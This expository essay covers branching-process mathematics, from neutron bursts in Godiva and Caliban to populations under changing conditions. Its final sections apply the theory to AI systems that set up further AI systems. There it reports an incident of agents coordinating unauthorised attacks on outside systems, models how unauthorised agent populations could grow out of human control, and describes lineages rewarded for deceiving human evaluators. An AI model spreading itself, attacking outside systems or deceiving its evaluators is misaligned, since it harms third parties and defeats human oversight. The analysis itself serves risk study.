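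Hansen reports that the resulting bursts were nearly identical in size and that each lasted about a ten-thousandth of a second. Their timing was unpredictable, but on average a burst came about three seconds after assembly. Godiva's neutrons take about a hundred-millionth of a second per generation, so a lasting chain needs only a few thousandths of a second to reach full power. Nearly all of the three seconds therefore passed before a lasting chain began.

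For neutrons, Hansen derived the same survival formula as above, and the mean wait for a lasting chain is one divided by the number of such chains the source starts per second. Near the threshold, the variance of a neutron's number of offspring is about 2, because most neutrons cause no fission and the others release two or three neutrons at a time. *Godiva II* (Wimett, White and colleagues, 1960) compared measured waits on an improved version of the reactor with a theory of this kind. *Theoretical Research of Weak Neutron Source Induced Bursts in Fast Neutron Reactor* (Liu and She, 2016) later found that the simple calculation fails badly.

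In Liu and She's example, each neutron leads to about 1.00035 prompt neutrons on average, and the uranium emits about 90 source neutrons per second. They estimate that one source neutron has a 0.00023 chance of starting a lasting chain, which implies an average wait of 49 seconds. Hansen's formula without their additional correction gives 0.00034 and 33 seconds. The measured average wait was about three seconds.

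The missing tries come from the failed chains. By duality, they behave like chains with a mean of 0.99965, so they contain about 1/0.00035, or 2,900, neutrons on average. That is about 1,100 fissions per failed chain, a figure Liu and She also reach by a different route. About 0.7% of fission neutrons are delayed, so an average failed chain leaves behind some 20 delayed neutrons, which emerge over the following seconds and each start a new chain.

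Liu and She calculate that the supply of new founders rises from 90 per second at assembly to about 690 after one second and 1,360 after three. With this correction, the predicted average wait is 3.05 seconds, and the predicted spread of waits also matches the measurements well. Wimett's team had also obtained a good fit, but only by adding a parameter adjusted to the data.

The agreement deserves some caution because Liu and She treat the supply of delayed neutrons as a smooth average. A few very large failed chains produce most of these neutrons, just as a few very large families account for most of the total progeny just below the threshold. The supply in any one run would therefore be more erratic than their calculation assumes.

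### Slower starts in Godiva and Caliban

If the assembly stays below the point where prompt neutrons can sustain a chain on their own, a lasting chain depends on delayed neutrons, as in the Chicago pile, and grows much more slowly. Hansen lists 22 runs in which operators set Godiva 70% of the way from critical to that point and timed how long it took to reach a fixed power. The times ranged from 25.4 to 43.9 seconds, with an average of 31.8 and a standard deviation of nearly 5.

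Hansen's theory predicted an average of 32.5 seconds, close to the observed average, but only about half the observed variance. By his formula, the wait for the first lasting chain accounts for only about two and a half of the 32.5 seconds, and the chain's growth takes up the rest. He had treated this growth as smooth, and he concluded that it is considerably more erratic in this range.

Experiments on the French reactor Caliban were run both above and below the prompt threshold. *Burst wait time simulation of CALIBAN reactor at delayed super-critical state* reports that above the threshold, the probability that a chain does not die out was enough to reproduce the waits for a burst with very good agreement. Below it, that probability alone does not give the distribution of waits, because the chain's growth takes up so much of the time.

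Winter, Cooling and colleagues (2018), in *Importance of parametric uncertainty in predicting probability distributions for burst wait-times*, modelled a Caliban experiment set about 27% of the way to the prompt threshold. They calculated an average wait of 211 seconds with a standard deviation of 13 seconds, or 6% of the average. If the wait depended on a single success at a constant rate, the standard deviation would equal the average. So close to critical, the power rises slowly enough for source neutrons to start many overlapping chains, so chance differences between individual chains matter less.

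Winter and colleagues also applied their method to a 1958 accident at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, where a solution of enriched uranium collected in a drum and became critical as water flowed in. Nobody knows how many neutrons the solution emitted by itself, so they tried two values. With 30 neutrons per second, the solution took an average of 47.0 seconds after becoming critical to reach a chosen fission rate, with a standard deviation of 2.1 seconds. With 315 per second, the average was 43.1 seconds and the standard deviation 0.8. With about ten times as many founders, the solution reached that rate slightly sooner and at a much more predictable time.

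In such accidents the delay is dangerous. When operators withdraw control rods from a reactor with a weak source, the multiplication factor may pass one while the power stays low, because no lasting chain has started. Nothing heats up, so nothing pushes the factor back down, and it keeps rising as long as the rods keep moving. When a chain does take hold, it may grow much faster than it would have a few seconds earlier. Winter and colleagues therefore suggest calculating how fast operators can withdraw the rods while keeping the chance of a dangerous surge below a chosen limit, such as one in a hundred million.

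## Shared luck, changing conditions and several types

At m = 1.02, a population with 75 founders lasts 19 times out of 20, because 75 independent lines are unlikely to all die out. Real lines are often less independent, since a drought, for example, hits every family in a district at once. Conditions can also get steadily worse, and a population may contain several types of individual that reproduce differently. All these cases still have a threshold between certain extinction and possible survival, but comparing a single average m with one no longer locates it.

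### Good and bad generations

Suppose that good and bad generations are equally likely, and that m is 2 for everybody alive in a good generation and 0.45 for everybody alive in a bad one. Under the two-or-none rule, everybody leaves two offspring in a good generation, and each individual has a 22.5% chance of leaving two in a bad generation. Probabilists call such shared conditions a random environment.

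The average of m is 1.225. Each generation's conditions are independent of the past, so the expected size grows by this factor every generation and reaches 1.225²⁰, or about 58, after 20 generations, even though every line is certain to die out.

The most likely outcome is ten good generations and ten bad ones. Given those conditions, the expected size is the product of the twenty values of m, in any order: 2¹⁰ × 0.45¹⁰ = 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. Each pair of one good and one bad generation reduces the expected size by a tenth, because doubling does not make up for a fall to 45%. The figure of 58 comes mostly from rare sequences with many good generations. Those with at least 16 out of 20 occur about six times in a thousand and account for 70% of the expected size.

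In the long run, the share of good generations approaches one half, so a line's expected size given the actual conditions shrinks by about 5% per generation. The chance that the line is still alive cannot exceed its expected size, so that chance also falls to zero.

Logarithms turn the product of the m values into a sum, so in the long run the product grows if the average of log m is above zero and shrinks if it is below. Here log 2 = 0.693 and log 0.45 = −0.799, so the average is −0.053 and the product shrinks.

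In *Extinction and Exponential Growth in Random Environments*, Keiding (1974) derives the same rule from the ordinary theory. If good and bad generations strictly alternate, every second generation forms an ordinary Galton–Watson process with mean offspring number 2 × 0.45 = 0.9, so the process is subcritical.

Smith and Wilkinson (1969) proved in *On Branching Processes in Random Environments* that, when conditions are drawn independently in each generation, extinction is certain if the average of log m is zero or less. If the average is above zero, a line can last for ever, provided one further requirement is met. Athreya and Karlin (1971), in *On Branching Processes with Random Environments*, extended the theory to correlated conditions, such as runs of good years, provided their statistical pattern stays the same over time. The biologists Richard Lewontin and Dan Cohen published the same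 criterion independently in 1969. As Keiding points out, Lewontin and Cohen's model has no separate individuals, so the population can shrink towards zero but never reach it.

Smith and Wilkinson's further condition concerns generations in which hardly anyone has children. Suppose that m is always 2, but that in some generations nearly everybody is childless and a few individuals have enormous families. A population that has grown to about 2ⁿ members will probably die out if each member's chance of having any children falls far below 1/2ⁿ. If such generations are frequent enough, one will eventually wipe out the population however fast it grows. *One Explicitly Solvable Model For The Galton-Watson Processes In the Random Environment* (2020) calls a process "weak super-critical" if the average of log m is above zero but the chance of extinction still tends to one.

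### On the threshold

If m is 2 or 0.5 with equal probability, log m averages exactly zero. The expected size then grows by a quarter in every generation, but extinction is certain. The running total of log m rises and falls like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, so it eventually drops below any level. Afanasyev, Geiger and colleagues (2005), in *Criticality for branching processes in random environment*, show that the chance that the population is still alive is at most the number of founders multiplied by the lowest value that the product of the means has reached so far. This limit holds even if the product later recovers, because an extinct population stays extinct.

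Kolmogorov estimated that, with constant conditions, a critical line's chance of being alive in generation n falls like 1/n. Afanasyev and colleagues showed that it falls more slowly, like 1/√n, when conditions change and log m has mean zero and finite variance. Surviving lines are also much larger in this case, because they have mostly had good conditions, and the logarithm of their size grows roughly like √n.

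*Sudden extinction of a critical branching process in random environment* (2008) covers populations of this kind in which extreme values of log m are fairly common. If such a population dies out only after a very long time, the cause is typically a single very bad generation that wipes out an exponentially large number of individuals.

### Why more founders may not help

Let Q be the probability that one founder's line dies out under a given sequence of good and bad generations. Given the sequence, the founders' lines are independent, so N lines all die out with probability Q^N. The overall extinction risk is the average of Q^N over all possible sequences. If the average of log m is zero or less, Q is 1 for practically every sequence, so Q^N is also 1 however many founders there are.

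Extra founders delay extinction but don't prevent it. If m is 2 or 0.45 with equal probability in each generation, each tenfold increase in founders typically delays extinction by about 44 generations, so a million founders last about 260 generations longer than one.

When the average of log m is above zero, more founders do reduce the risk, but far more slowly than the ordinary formula qᴺ implies. Keiding derived an approximation for large populations with m close to one, without a full proof. Let a be the average of m minus one, and v the variance of m from generation to generation. Then the risk of extinction with N founders is about

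(1 + vN/σ²)^(1 − 2a/v)

provided that a is larger than v/2. If a is smaller, extinction is certain, so the average advantage has to exceed half the variance of the conditions. The table takes σ² = 1, an average m of 1.02 and v = 0.02, which means that m is typically between 0.88 and 1.16.

| Founders | Extinction risk, m always 1.02 | Extinction risk, m varies around 1.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.961 | 0.980 |
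| 75 | 0.050 | 0.40 |
| 150 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| 950 | practically 0 | 0.05 |

A lone founder faces nearly the same risk in both columns, because the main danger is that it has no children. For a large population, most of the risk comes from a run of bad generations.

Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations whose members all faced the same changing conditions. Each population started with 100 members. Offspring numbers were Poisson, with mean m = 0.76 in about a third of generations and 1.16 in the rest. About 75% of the populations survived 100 generations, whereas more than 99% would have survived if the 100 lines had been independent. The gap disappeared when every individual had its own history of conditions, so a population can lower its risk by spreading its members over places whose bad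 years do not coincide.

Spreading out can help even if some habitats are poor. In another of their examples, m in a rich habitat is 0.7 in a third of generations and 1.2 in the others, while m in a poor habitat is always 0.98. A population that lives only in the rich habitat has an average m of 1.033 and an average log m of 0.0027. If it places 15% of its offspring in the poor habitat, average m falls to 1.025 but average log m rises to 0.0035. Okabe and colleagues found that survival was also highest for a mixture, although the best proportions depended on how many generations they simulated.

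The average of log m determines whether extinction is certain, but it does not rank populations by their chance of survival at a given time. Okabe and colleagues compared three populations in which m was equally likely to take either of two values: 0.8 or 0.75, 0.6 or 1.0, and 0.5 or 1.2. The average of log m is the same in all three, and all are certain to die out. After about 15 generations, the population with the most variable conditions (0.5 or 1.2) had the most survivors, because a few of its simulated histories contained long runs of good generations.

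### Growth without a permanent head start

In the ordinary supercritical process, the ratio of a line's size to mⁿ approaches a fixed value, so early luck gives the line a lasting proportional lead. With shared luck, the population's size keeps drifting away from any fixed exponential curve. Keiding describes a result he proved with Nielsen. After n generations, the logarithm of a surviving population's size is roughly normal, with mean n times the average of log m and standard deviation proportional to √n.

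Suppose that m is 2 or 0.6 with equal probability in each generation. The average of log m is 0.091, so the process is above the threshold. After 100 generations, the expected size per founder is about 9,000 under typical conditions and about 400 times larger under conditions one standard deviation better. The average over all conditions is 1.3¹⁰⁰, or about 250 billion, but almost no population comes close.

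If we divide the population size by the product of the values of m that actually occurred, the ratio again settles. The relative sizes of two lines that share the same conditions therefore settle too, as before, while the ratio between two populations in separate regions keeps changing.

### When conditions get steadily worse

Conditions can also change in a predictable direction. Suppose that m is 1.2 for the founder and falls by 0.02 in each generation. The expected size is the product of the means so far:

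| Generation | Its members' m | Expected size | Chance that the line is alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 2.10 | 0.373 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.80 | 0.284 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.143 |
| 30 | 0.60 | 0.034 | 0.011 |

The last column assumes the two-or-none rule. The process is supercritical for ten generations, and the expected size peaks at 2.8 times its starting value. By generation 20, m has been below one for nine generations, but the expected size is still above its starting value. An observer who measured only the size of the population would be late to notice that m had fallen below one.

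Extinction is certain because the product of the means tends to zero. It would also be certain if the means stopped falling at m = 0.9. Having many founders makes the rise and fall smoother but does not add much time. With a thousand founders, the expected population size falls to one around generation 36, and with a million it does so about eight generations later.

Because a child starts under different conditions from its parent, the equation q = f(q) becomes q = f(q′), where f is the present generating function and q′ is the extinction probability for a founder in the next generation. Each generation has its own equation of this form, and Morand (2024), in *Galton-Watson processes in dynamical environments*, writes the resulting chain for conditions that follow any fixed rule. To find the chance of extinction by generation n, one starts with zero in the last generation and works backwards,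 applying each generation's function in turn. This takes more work than the ordinary recursion, because a larger n means starting the calculation again.

In one of Morand's examples, whether extinction is certain can depend on the starting point alone. Offspring numbers are Poisson with mean m = e^(0.5 cos 2πx), where x is a position around a circle, measured from 0 to 1. The mean is highest at x = 0 and lowest at x = 1/2. Each generation, x doubles, and any whole turns are dropped. A process that starts at x = 0 stays there, with m = 1.65. One that starts at x = 1/3 alternates between 1/3 and 2/3, where m is 0.78. From nearly every other starting point, the average of log m is zero, so extinction is certain.

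### When m above one is not enough

If conditions change, a line can be certain to die out even though m is above one in every generation and the expected size grows without limit. Take Poisson offspring with

m = 1 + 1/n

for the parents of generation n, so that the means are 2, 1.5, 1.33 and so on. The expected size is n + 1.

At m = 1, the reciprocal of the chance that a line is still alive grows by about σ²/2 each generation. When m changes between generations, each generation's contribution is divided by the expected size at that point, because chance matters less in a larger population. For this process the contributions are therefore about ½, ½ × ½, ½ × ⅓, and so on. Their sum grows without bound, so the chance of being alive tends to zero, but so slowly that about one line in seven is still alive after a million generations.

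With m = 1 + 2/n, the expected sizes are 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, and their reciprocals add up to 2. The reciprocal of the chance of being alive therefore stays bounded, so some lines last for ever.

Kersting (2017), in *A unifying approach to branching processes in varying environment*, proves an extinction criterion for almost any sequence of offspring distributions. Each generation has a term equal to its offspring variance divided by the square of its offspring mean and by the expected size of the previous generation. Under a mild condition on large families, extinction is certain exactly when the sum of these terms is infinite. For offspring distributions like the Poisson, survival roughly requires the expected size to grow faster than linearly with time.

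The variance therefore helps set the threshold, which it never does under constant conditions. Kersting gives an example in which each parent in generation n has n + 2 offspring with probability 1/n and otherwise none. The expected population size grows like n²/2, but the increasing variance makes extinction certain.

The opposite can happen if the variance shrinks towards zero. In another of his examples, a parent in generation n leaves none or two, each with probability 1/(2n²), and otherwise exactly one. The mean is always one, yet a line may last for ever, because almost every parent in later generations leaves exactly one offspring. The population can then settle at a fixed size, so a line no longer has to either die out or grow without limit. The ratio of the population size to its expected value still converges, and under Kersting's condition the limit is above zero for every line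 that survives.

All these means change with time, regardless of how the population changes. If m depends on population size, the lines of descent are no longer independent.

### Several types of individual

Suppose now that conditions are constant but there are two types of individual, A and B, with these mean numbers of offspring:

| Parent | Offspring of type A | Offspring of type B |
|---|---|---|
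| A | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 |

If each type produced only its own kind, both would have m = 0.7 and die out. Because each also produces the other, the population can grow. Two founders, one of each type, leave an average of 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 offspring of type A and 1.2 of type B, so the expected numbers of both grow by a fifth each generation.

A table of numbers like this is a matrix. If one generation multiplies a particular mix of types by the same factor throughout, that factor is an eigenvalue of the matrix. The largest eigenvalue, ρ, replaces m. As long as each type can eventually give rise to the other, extinction is certain when ρ is at most one and survival is possible when it is above one. (The exception, as with one type, is a process in which everybody always leaves exactly one offspring.) For two types,

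ρ = (a + d)/2 + √(((a − d)/2)² + bc)

where a and d are the mean numbers of offspring of the parent's own type, and b and c are the mean numbers of the other type. Here this gives 0.7 + √0.25 = 1.2.

The ordinary threshold explains why this works. The As in a family form an ordinary branching process if we count as an A's "offspring" the next As on each line of descent below it, skipping any Bs in between. An A has an average of 0.7 such offspring directly. It also has an average of 0.5 children of type B. Each of these starts a line of Bs with 1/(1 − 0.7) = 3.33 members on average, and each member has an average of 0.5 children of type A. That adds 0.5 × 3.33 × 0.5 = 0.83, for a total of 1.53, so the process is supercritical. Its mean is larger than 1.2 because one step may take several generations.

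The plain average of the two types' offspring numbers is not a reliable guide to whether the population is subcritical. Suppose that a B leaves only 0.1 offspring of type A on average, and everything else stays the same. An A then leaves 1.2 offspring in total and a B leaves 0.8, and the plain average of these totals is exactly one. But ρ is 0.7 + √0.05 ≈ 0.92, so the population is subcritical. Bs come to make up about 69% of it, so their lower total gets more weight than the As' higher one.

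The Chicago pile was a process of this kind, with prompt and delayed neutrons as its two types. If both are equally likely to cause fission, ρ is the multiplication factor, 1.0006.

Strictly alternating conditions fit the same scheme. Members of good generations are type A and members of bad generations are type B. On average, an A leaves 2 offspring of type B and a B leaves 0.45 offspring of type A. Neither type produces its own kind, so ρ = √(2 × 0.45) = 0.949. This is the same 5% loss per generation that the average of log m gives.

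Above the threshold, most of the earlier results carry over with ρ in place of m. Lines can still die out early, surviving ones eventually grow like ρⁿ, and the proportions of the types settle at fixed values. But each type has its own extinction probability, so a pair of equations replaces q = f(q). Suppose that offspring numbers are Poisson, with these means:

| Parent | Offspring of type A | Offspring of type B |
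|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.7 |

Again ρ = 1.2, and in the long run there are two Bs for every A. The extinction probabilities solve

q_A = e^(−0.7(1 − q_A) − 1.0(1 − q_B))

q_B = e^(−0.25(1 − q_A) − 0.7(1 − q_B))

and repeated substitution from zero gives 0.60 for a founder of type A and 0.77 for one of type B. With several founders, the risk is the product of their separate probabilities, so it depends on how many there are of each type.

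If the types are linked in only one direction, the founder's type can matter even more. Suppose stem cells in a tumour can produce both stem cells and ordinary cancer cells, but ordinary cells produce only their own kind. If a stem cell leaves 1.1 stem cells on average and an ordinary cell leaves 0.9 ordinary cells, ρ is 1.1. A single stem cell may start a tumour that grows for ever, but the line of a single ordinary cell is certain to die out.

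## When AI systems create further AI systems

A running AI system that sets up other AI systems almost literally has offspring. Two papers from 2026 model such populations, one by counting running systems and the other by following AI designs as they produce new designs.

### Units that work alone

In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) ask when a population of AI agents that nobody authorised would stay small and when it would grow out of control. No one has observed such growth, and they call their model a toy theory. They were responding partly to an incident in which OpenAI's agents used a shared message board to coordinate unauthorised attacks on outside systems.

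The individual in their model is a "unit", one active AI system that can help add others. A stored copy of an AI model does not count until it runs, and a controller with several helpers counts as one unit if they act as a single system. Units drop out when, for example, they exhaust their computing budget or someone shuts them down.

Time runs in periods of length τ, the average duration of an attempt to add units. In the simplest version, each of the N units makes its own attempt in every period. An attempt succeeds with probability p, and a success adds κ units on average. Meanwhile a fraction μ of the existing units drops out. The population gains κpN units and loses μN, so

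τ dN/dt = N(κp − μ)

where dN/dt is the rate at which N changes. The population grows if p is above the critical success probability

p_crit = μ/κ

If a tenth of the units drop out in each period and each success adds three, p_crit is 1/30. The number of units, N, cancels out because doubling it doubles both the gains and the losses. Independent units therefore have no critical population size, and ten million of them tend to dwindle under the same conditions as ten.

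This is the Galton–Watson threshold in different notation. If we count a unit still running at the end of a period as one of its own offspring, then m = 1 − μ + κp, which is above one exactly when p is above μ/κ.

The equation leaves out chance, however. It treats N as a smooth quantity, so above the threshold even a single unit is sure to multiply. To put chance back, suppose that in each period a unit drops out with probability 0.1 and, independently, gains three more units with probability 0.05. These numbers are purely illustrative and do not describe any real system. The mean is m = 0.9 + 0.15 = 1.05, and the generating function is

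f(s) = (0.1 + 0.9s)(0.95 + 0.05s³)

The first factor covers the unit itself and the second covers its gains. The smallest solution of q = f(q) is about 0.80.

| Units at the start | Extinct within 10 periods | Extinct within 20 periods | Ever extinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

A single unit runs for ten periods on average, and about two times in three it stops before adding anything. For ten units, the chance that all their lines die out is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11.

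The growth equation also uses only the average gain, κ. If a success adds 30 units instead of three but is ten times rarer, m is still 1.05 and the equation predicts the same growth. But the extinction probability rises to 0.97 when starting from one unit and 0.75 when starting from ten.

### How collaboration creates a critical size

Crawley and Tanaka are more concerned with units that work together. In the second version of their model, all N units pool their efforts in one joint attempt per period, which succeeds with probability p(N). A success adds κ units for every member, or κN in all. The equation becomes

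τ dN/dt = N(κp(N) − μ)

As before, the population grows if p(N) is above μ/κ, but p(N) now depends on the number of units, N. If p(N) rises with N, a small population may shrink while a larger population of identical units grows.

Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who with a colleague found in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone. *Pushed beyond the brink*, a paper on population extinction, distinguishes it from a weak Allee effect, in which individuals do better in denser populations but replace themselves even when scarce.

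To find the critical size, one has to know how p(N) rises. Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible steps. They assume that each small increase in search depth resolves a constant fraction of the cases that have failed so far, and that the work needed grows exponentially with depth. If useful work is proportional to N, then

1 − p(N) = (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

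Here p_ref is the success probability at some tested size N_ref, and β, the "collaboration gain", measures how much extra members help. Each doubling of the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β). Setting p(N) equal to p_crit gives the critical size:

N_crit = N_ref ((1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit))^(1/β)

In their example, 16 units succeed 10% of the time, growth requires a 20% success rate, and β is 0.035, so each doubling of the number of units removes only about 2.4% of the remaining failures. The critical size is then about 463. A laboratory that tested up to 16 units would see the population tend to shrink and could wrongly conclude that a population of a thousand would too. That conclusion would be correct if the units worked independently.

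The figure of 463 is only an illustration, and it is very sensitive to its inputs because the exponent 1/β is nearly 29. If the fraction of units that drop out were 50% larger, p_crit would be 0.3 and the critical size would be about 21,000. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to success rates that OpenAI published for one, four and sixteen agents on a software security benchmark, and got values between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With the other inputs unchanged, that range gives critical sizes from about 90 to 1,800.

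Each of those fits uses three data points, and the benchmark does not measure whether agents can add further agents. Crawley and Tanaka present the fits as a consistency check and warn against extrapolating them. They also note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but has published results on security-related tasks only for groups of up to 16 agents.

They suggest enlarging populations gradually in controlled settings, measuring p(N) along the way, and re-estimating the critical size for each new generation of models.

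Coordination may also become harder as the group grows. Crawley and Tanaka tried several assumptions about how useful work increases with N, keeping the other inputs of the example:

| Useful work | Populations that grow |
|---|---|
| Proportional to N | Above 463 |
| Proportional to N^0.72 | Above 1,714 |
| Levels off on a scale of 1,500 units | Above 550 |
| Peaks at 1,500 units, then falls | Between 761 and 2,610 |

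In the third case, no population of any size grows if β is below about 0.026.

In all four rows, a success adds units in proportion to the current population. The threshold depends on this assumption as much as on collaboration. If a success instead added 100 units whatever the size of the group, and a tenth of the units dropped out per period, then with the same p(N) a group of 16 would gain ten units per period on average and lose fewer than two. Growth would slow as losses mounted, and the population would settle at about 170, with no critical size above which it takes off. Crawley and Tanaka justify the proportional assumption by arguing that one success may let every member add units in parallel, which is plausible for only some kinds of success.

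### Chance in a collaborating population

A joint attempt succeeds or fails for every member of the population at once, much as a good or bad year affects them all. The average of log m therefore matters as well as the average of m.

Suppose that a success adds half a unit per member and that a tenth of the units drop out in each period. Then p_crit is 0.2, as in the example above. At 463 units, the population multiplies by 1.4 in one period out of five and by 0.9 in the others. Its expected size stays level, but a typical run of five periods multiplies it by 1.4 × 0.9⁴, or 0.92. A typical population doesn't grow until p(N) reaches about 0.24, which takes roughly 1,900 units. Between 463 and 1,900 units, the expected population rises while a typical one falls.

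*Pushed beyond the brink* derives a similar condition for ecological populations whose members all face the same random conditions. Such a population persists only if the geometric mean of its fitness at low density is above one. Shared fluctuations can turn a weak Allee effect into a strong one, so a population that would recover from any size in constant conditions may have a critical size when conditions vary.

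With chance included, the critical size is no longer a sharp boundary, because a population that starts below it may still grow past it and one that starts above it may collapse. In a talk at the University of Idaho, Brian Dennis considered the probability that a population with an Allee effect falls to some low level before it reaches some high one. Plotted against the starting size, this probability has an inflection point at the critical size of the model without chance, and it changes quickly there.

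For the example with half a unit gained per member, treating the logarithm of N as a random walk gives a rough estimate that a population of 463 has about one chance in ten of taking off, and one of 1,900 a little less than an even chance. If the units are independent instead, the extinction risk is qᴺ, which falls by the same factor with every additional founder.

The equation q = f(q) also fails when units cooperate, because a new unit's chances then depend on how many others are running. *Scaling limits of general population processes* (2018) describes the same problem in a general model, where a cooperative effect rules out the generating-function method.

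Growth cannot continue for ever in any of these models if computing resources are limited. Crawley and Tanaka set this limit aside by keeping κ constant. *On the Establishment, Persistence, and Inevitable Extinction of Populations* (2014) studies populations whose reproduction falls as their numbers rise. It shows that a population with a fixed carrying capacity K, the size at which its members only just replace themselves, must eventually die out, but has a positive chance of first reaching a size close to K, in a time proportional to log K.

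According to Ovaskainen and Meerson (2010), in *Stochastic models of population extinction*, the average time the population then takes to go extinct grows exponentially with K if chance affects each individual independently, but only as a power of K if strong random shocks hit all individuals at once.

### Designs that design their successors

Crawley and Tanaka hold the mix of systems fixed. In Harris's *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), each generation of AI systems designs the next, so descendants may have little in common with their ancestors.

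Harris places all possible programs on an infinite tree that starts from one root program. Each program proposes its successors with fixed probabilities, and a design never recurs further down the tree. Humans control the computing resources and give each program a fitness, which is the amount of computing they allocate to its descendants. The amount of a program in one generation is its parent's amount in the previous generation, multiplied by the parent's fitness and by the probability that the parent proposes that program.

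For a process with several types, the eigenvalue ρ gave the long-run growth factor once the proportions of the types had settled. On Harris's tree the types are always new, so there are no settled proportions. He replaces ρ with the lineage exponent. Let F₀ be the fitness of a program, F₁ the mean fitness of its immediate successors, F₂ that of the generation after, and so on. Each generation multiplies the total amount of descendants by its mean fitness, and the lineage exponent is

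g = the limit of (F₀ × F₁ × … × Fₛ₋₁)^(1/s) as s grows

This is a geometric mean over generations of the arithmetic mean within each generation. The limit may not exist. For example, if mean fitness alternates between 1 and 2 over rapidly lengthening stretches, the running geometric mean oscillates without converging. In such cases, Harris uses its upper and lower bounds.

A program's immediate fitness may be a poor guide to its exponent. For example, a program of fitness 1 might have two kinds of successors, each producing only its own kind. Nine in ten have fitness 1, and one in ten has fitness 1.5. The fitter kind makes up more than half of the lineage by the seventh generation and nearly all of it later, so the founding program's exponent is 1.5. Its less fit successors have an exponent of 1. Harris proves that a descendant's exponent is never higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's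 lineage includes the descendant's.

The exponent describes only expected amounts. If the founding program leaves exactly one successor, then in nine cases out of ten the fitter kind never appears, whereas in Harris's equations a tenth of a fitter system appears every time and starts to grow. The exponent also does not account for variance, which can make extinction certain even when the expected size grows.

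### A lineage that "dies out" while growing

Unlike Galton and Watson, Harris defines a lineage as extinct if its share of the population tends to zero, whatever happens to its numbers. He proves that a lineage goes extinct in this sense whenever its upper exponent is below the lower exponent of the whole population.

Suppose that one lineage grows by a factor of 1.1 per generation and another, starting from the same size, by 1.2. After 50 generations the first is 117 times its original size but makes up only about 1.3% of the total, so in Harris's terms it is dying out. If the two factors are instead 0.9 and 0.8, the first lineage "takes over" while both shrink towards zero, and in a process with whole individuals both would be certain to go extinct. Harris's definition compares lineages only with one another, so the threshold at one offspring each has no role in it.

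### Why fitness need not rise

Selection may make AI systems fitter in each generation. Fisher proved in 1930 that it does so when offspring inherit their parents' fitness exactly. In this case, mean fitness rises in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. If half of a population has fitness 1 and half has fitness 2, the mean is 1.5. The fitter half produces two-thirds of the next generation, so the mean rises to 1.67.

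The gain may disappear if successors differ from their parents. If every successor were a fifth less fit than its parent, mean fitness would fall to 1.33 despite selection. Harris's simplest case is a chain in which each program has only one possible successor. There are no alternatives to select among, so fitness can follow any sequence, including one that falls to zero. Even a capable system might design less fit successors because, as Harris points out, a temporary loss of fitness may be necessary for a later gain.

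He then looks for a condition that guarantees improvement. He assumes that every program has at least some fixed probability η of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only further copies. He also assumes that no reachable program has a fitness above some finite limit. Mean fitness then converges to the highest reachable value, and almost the whole population ends up with fitness close to it.

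The proof compares growth rates. A locked line grows each generation by a factor equal to its fitness. The unlocked population loses at least a fraction η of its offspring to locked lines in every generation, so it grows by a factor of at most (1 − η) times the maximum fitness. Locked copies of programs with nearly the maximum fitness grow faster than that and eventually crowd out everything else.

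Eventually, therefore, almost every running system is a copy that designs nothing new. The result also depends on averages, since the highest reachable value takes into account even programs that appear with tiny probability. A real population of a thousand systems could take a very long time to produce a design that each system proposes once in a trillion attempts.

A weaker condition, under which each program has probability η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, only keeps the long-run geometric mean above η times the maximum, or a twentieth of the maximum if η is 0.05. When fitness has no upper limit, even locking does not make the population uniformly fit, because very unfit programs can keep reappearing as a large share of it.

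Fitness is whatever attracts computing resources, so a program can be very fit without being useful. Harris considers a case where fitness is the sum of genuine capability and success at deceiving human evaluators, with the two inherited independently. Under locking and a finite limit, evolution drives both to their maximum. He tentatively suggests that allocating resources by objective tests instead of human judgement would remove the reward for deceiving evaluators, though programs could still exploit flaws in the tests.

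### Shutdowns and budgets

The table shows which Galton–Watson results for independent units survive three kinds of dependence.

| Result for independent units | Cooperation | Shared shutdown | Fixed computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit's m decides whether extinction is certain | Fails, because m depends on numbers | Fails | Fails, because lines compete |
| N founders die out with probability qᴺ | Overstates the risk | Understates the risk | Does not apply |
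| Expected size grows like mⁿ | Fails | Holds, if m includes the shutdowns | Fails |

If the illustrative units with m = 1.05 also face a 1% chance in each period that somebody shuts all of them down at once, the mean falls only to 1.05 × 0.99, or about 1.04. After 100 periods, the expected number of units is still about 48 per founder. But the chance that any unit is still running then is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37, and extinction is eventually certain. Starting with a thousand founders does not change this, although the formula qᴺ would put the extinction risk at practically zero.

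If people instead decide to run exactly 100 systems at a time, the population lasts as long as they keep doing so, and no line can outgrow that budget. Harris's shares still hold if the budget scales every program's allocation by the same factor, because the factor cancels, but not if people judge designs against one another, since a program's fitness then depends on what else is running. Harris leaves out such feedback, along with communication between AI systems.

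Suppose a budget allows 100 equally good systems in each generation, and each is the successor of a randomly chosen member of the previous generation. Every system then has one successor on average, as in a critical Galton–Watson process. In that process every line eventually dies out, but under the budget one of the 100 original lines comes to fill every place, after about 200 generations on average. Each founder has a 1% chance of being the ancestor of all systems from then on.

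## When improvements in AI speed up further improvements

One can count running AI systems, so in that respect at least their populations resemble Galton's families. But most theories of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems, concern capability rather than the number of systems. A better system helps researchers build its successor sooner, and the successor helps them more. Capability does not come in whole individuals that leave two offspring or none, but several writers have still looked for a number analogous to m.

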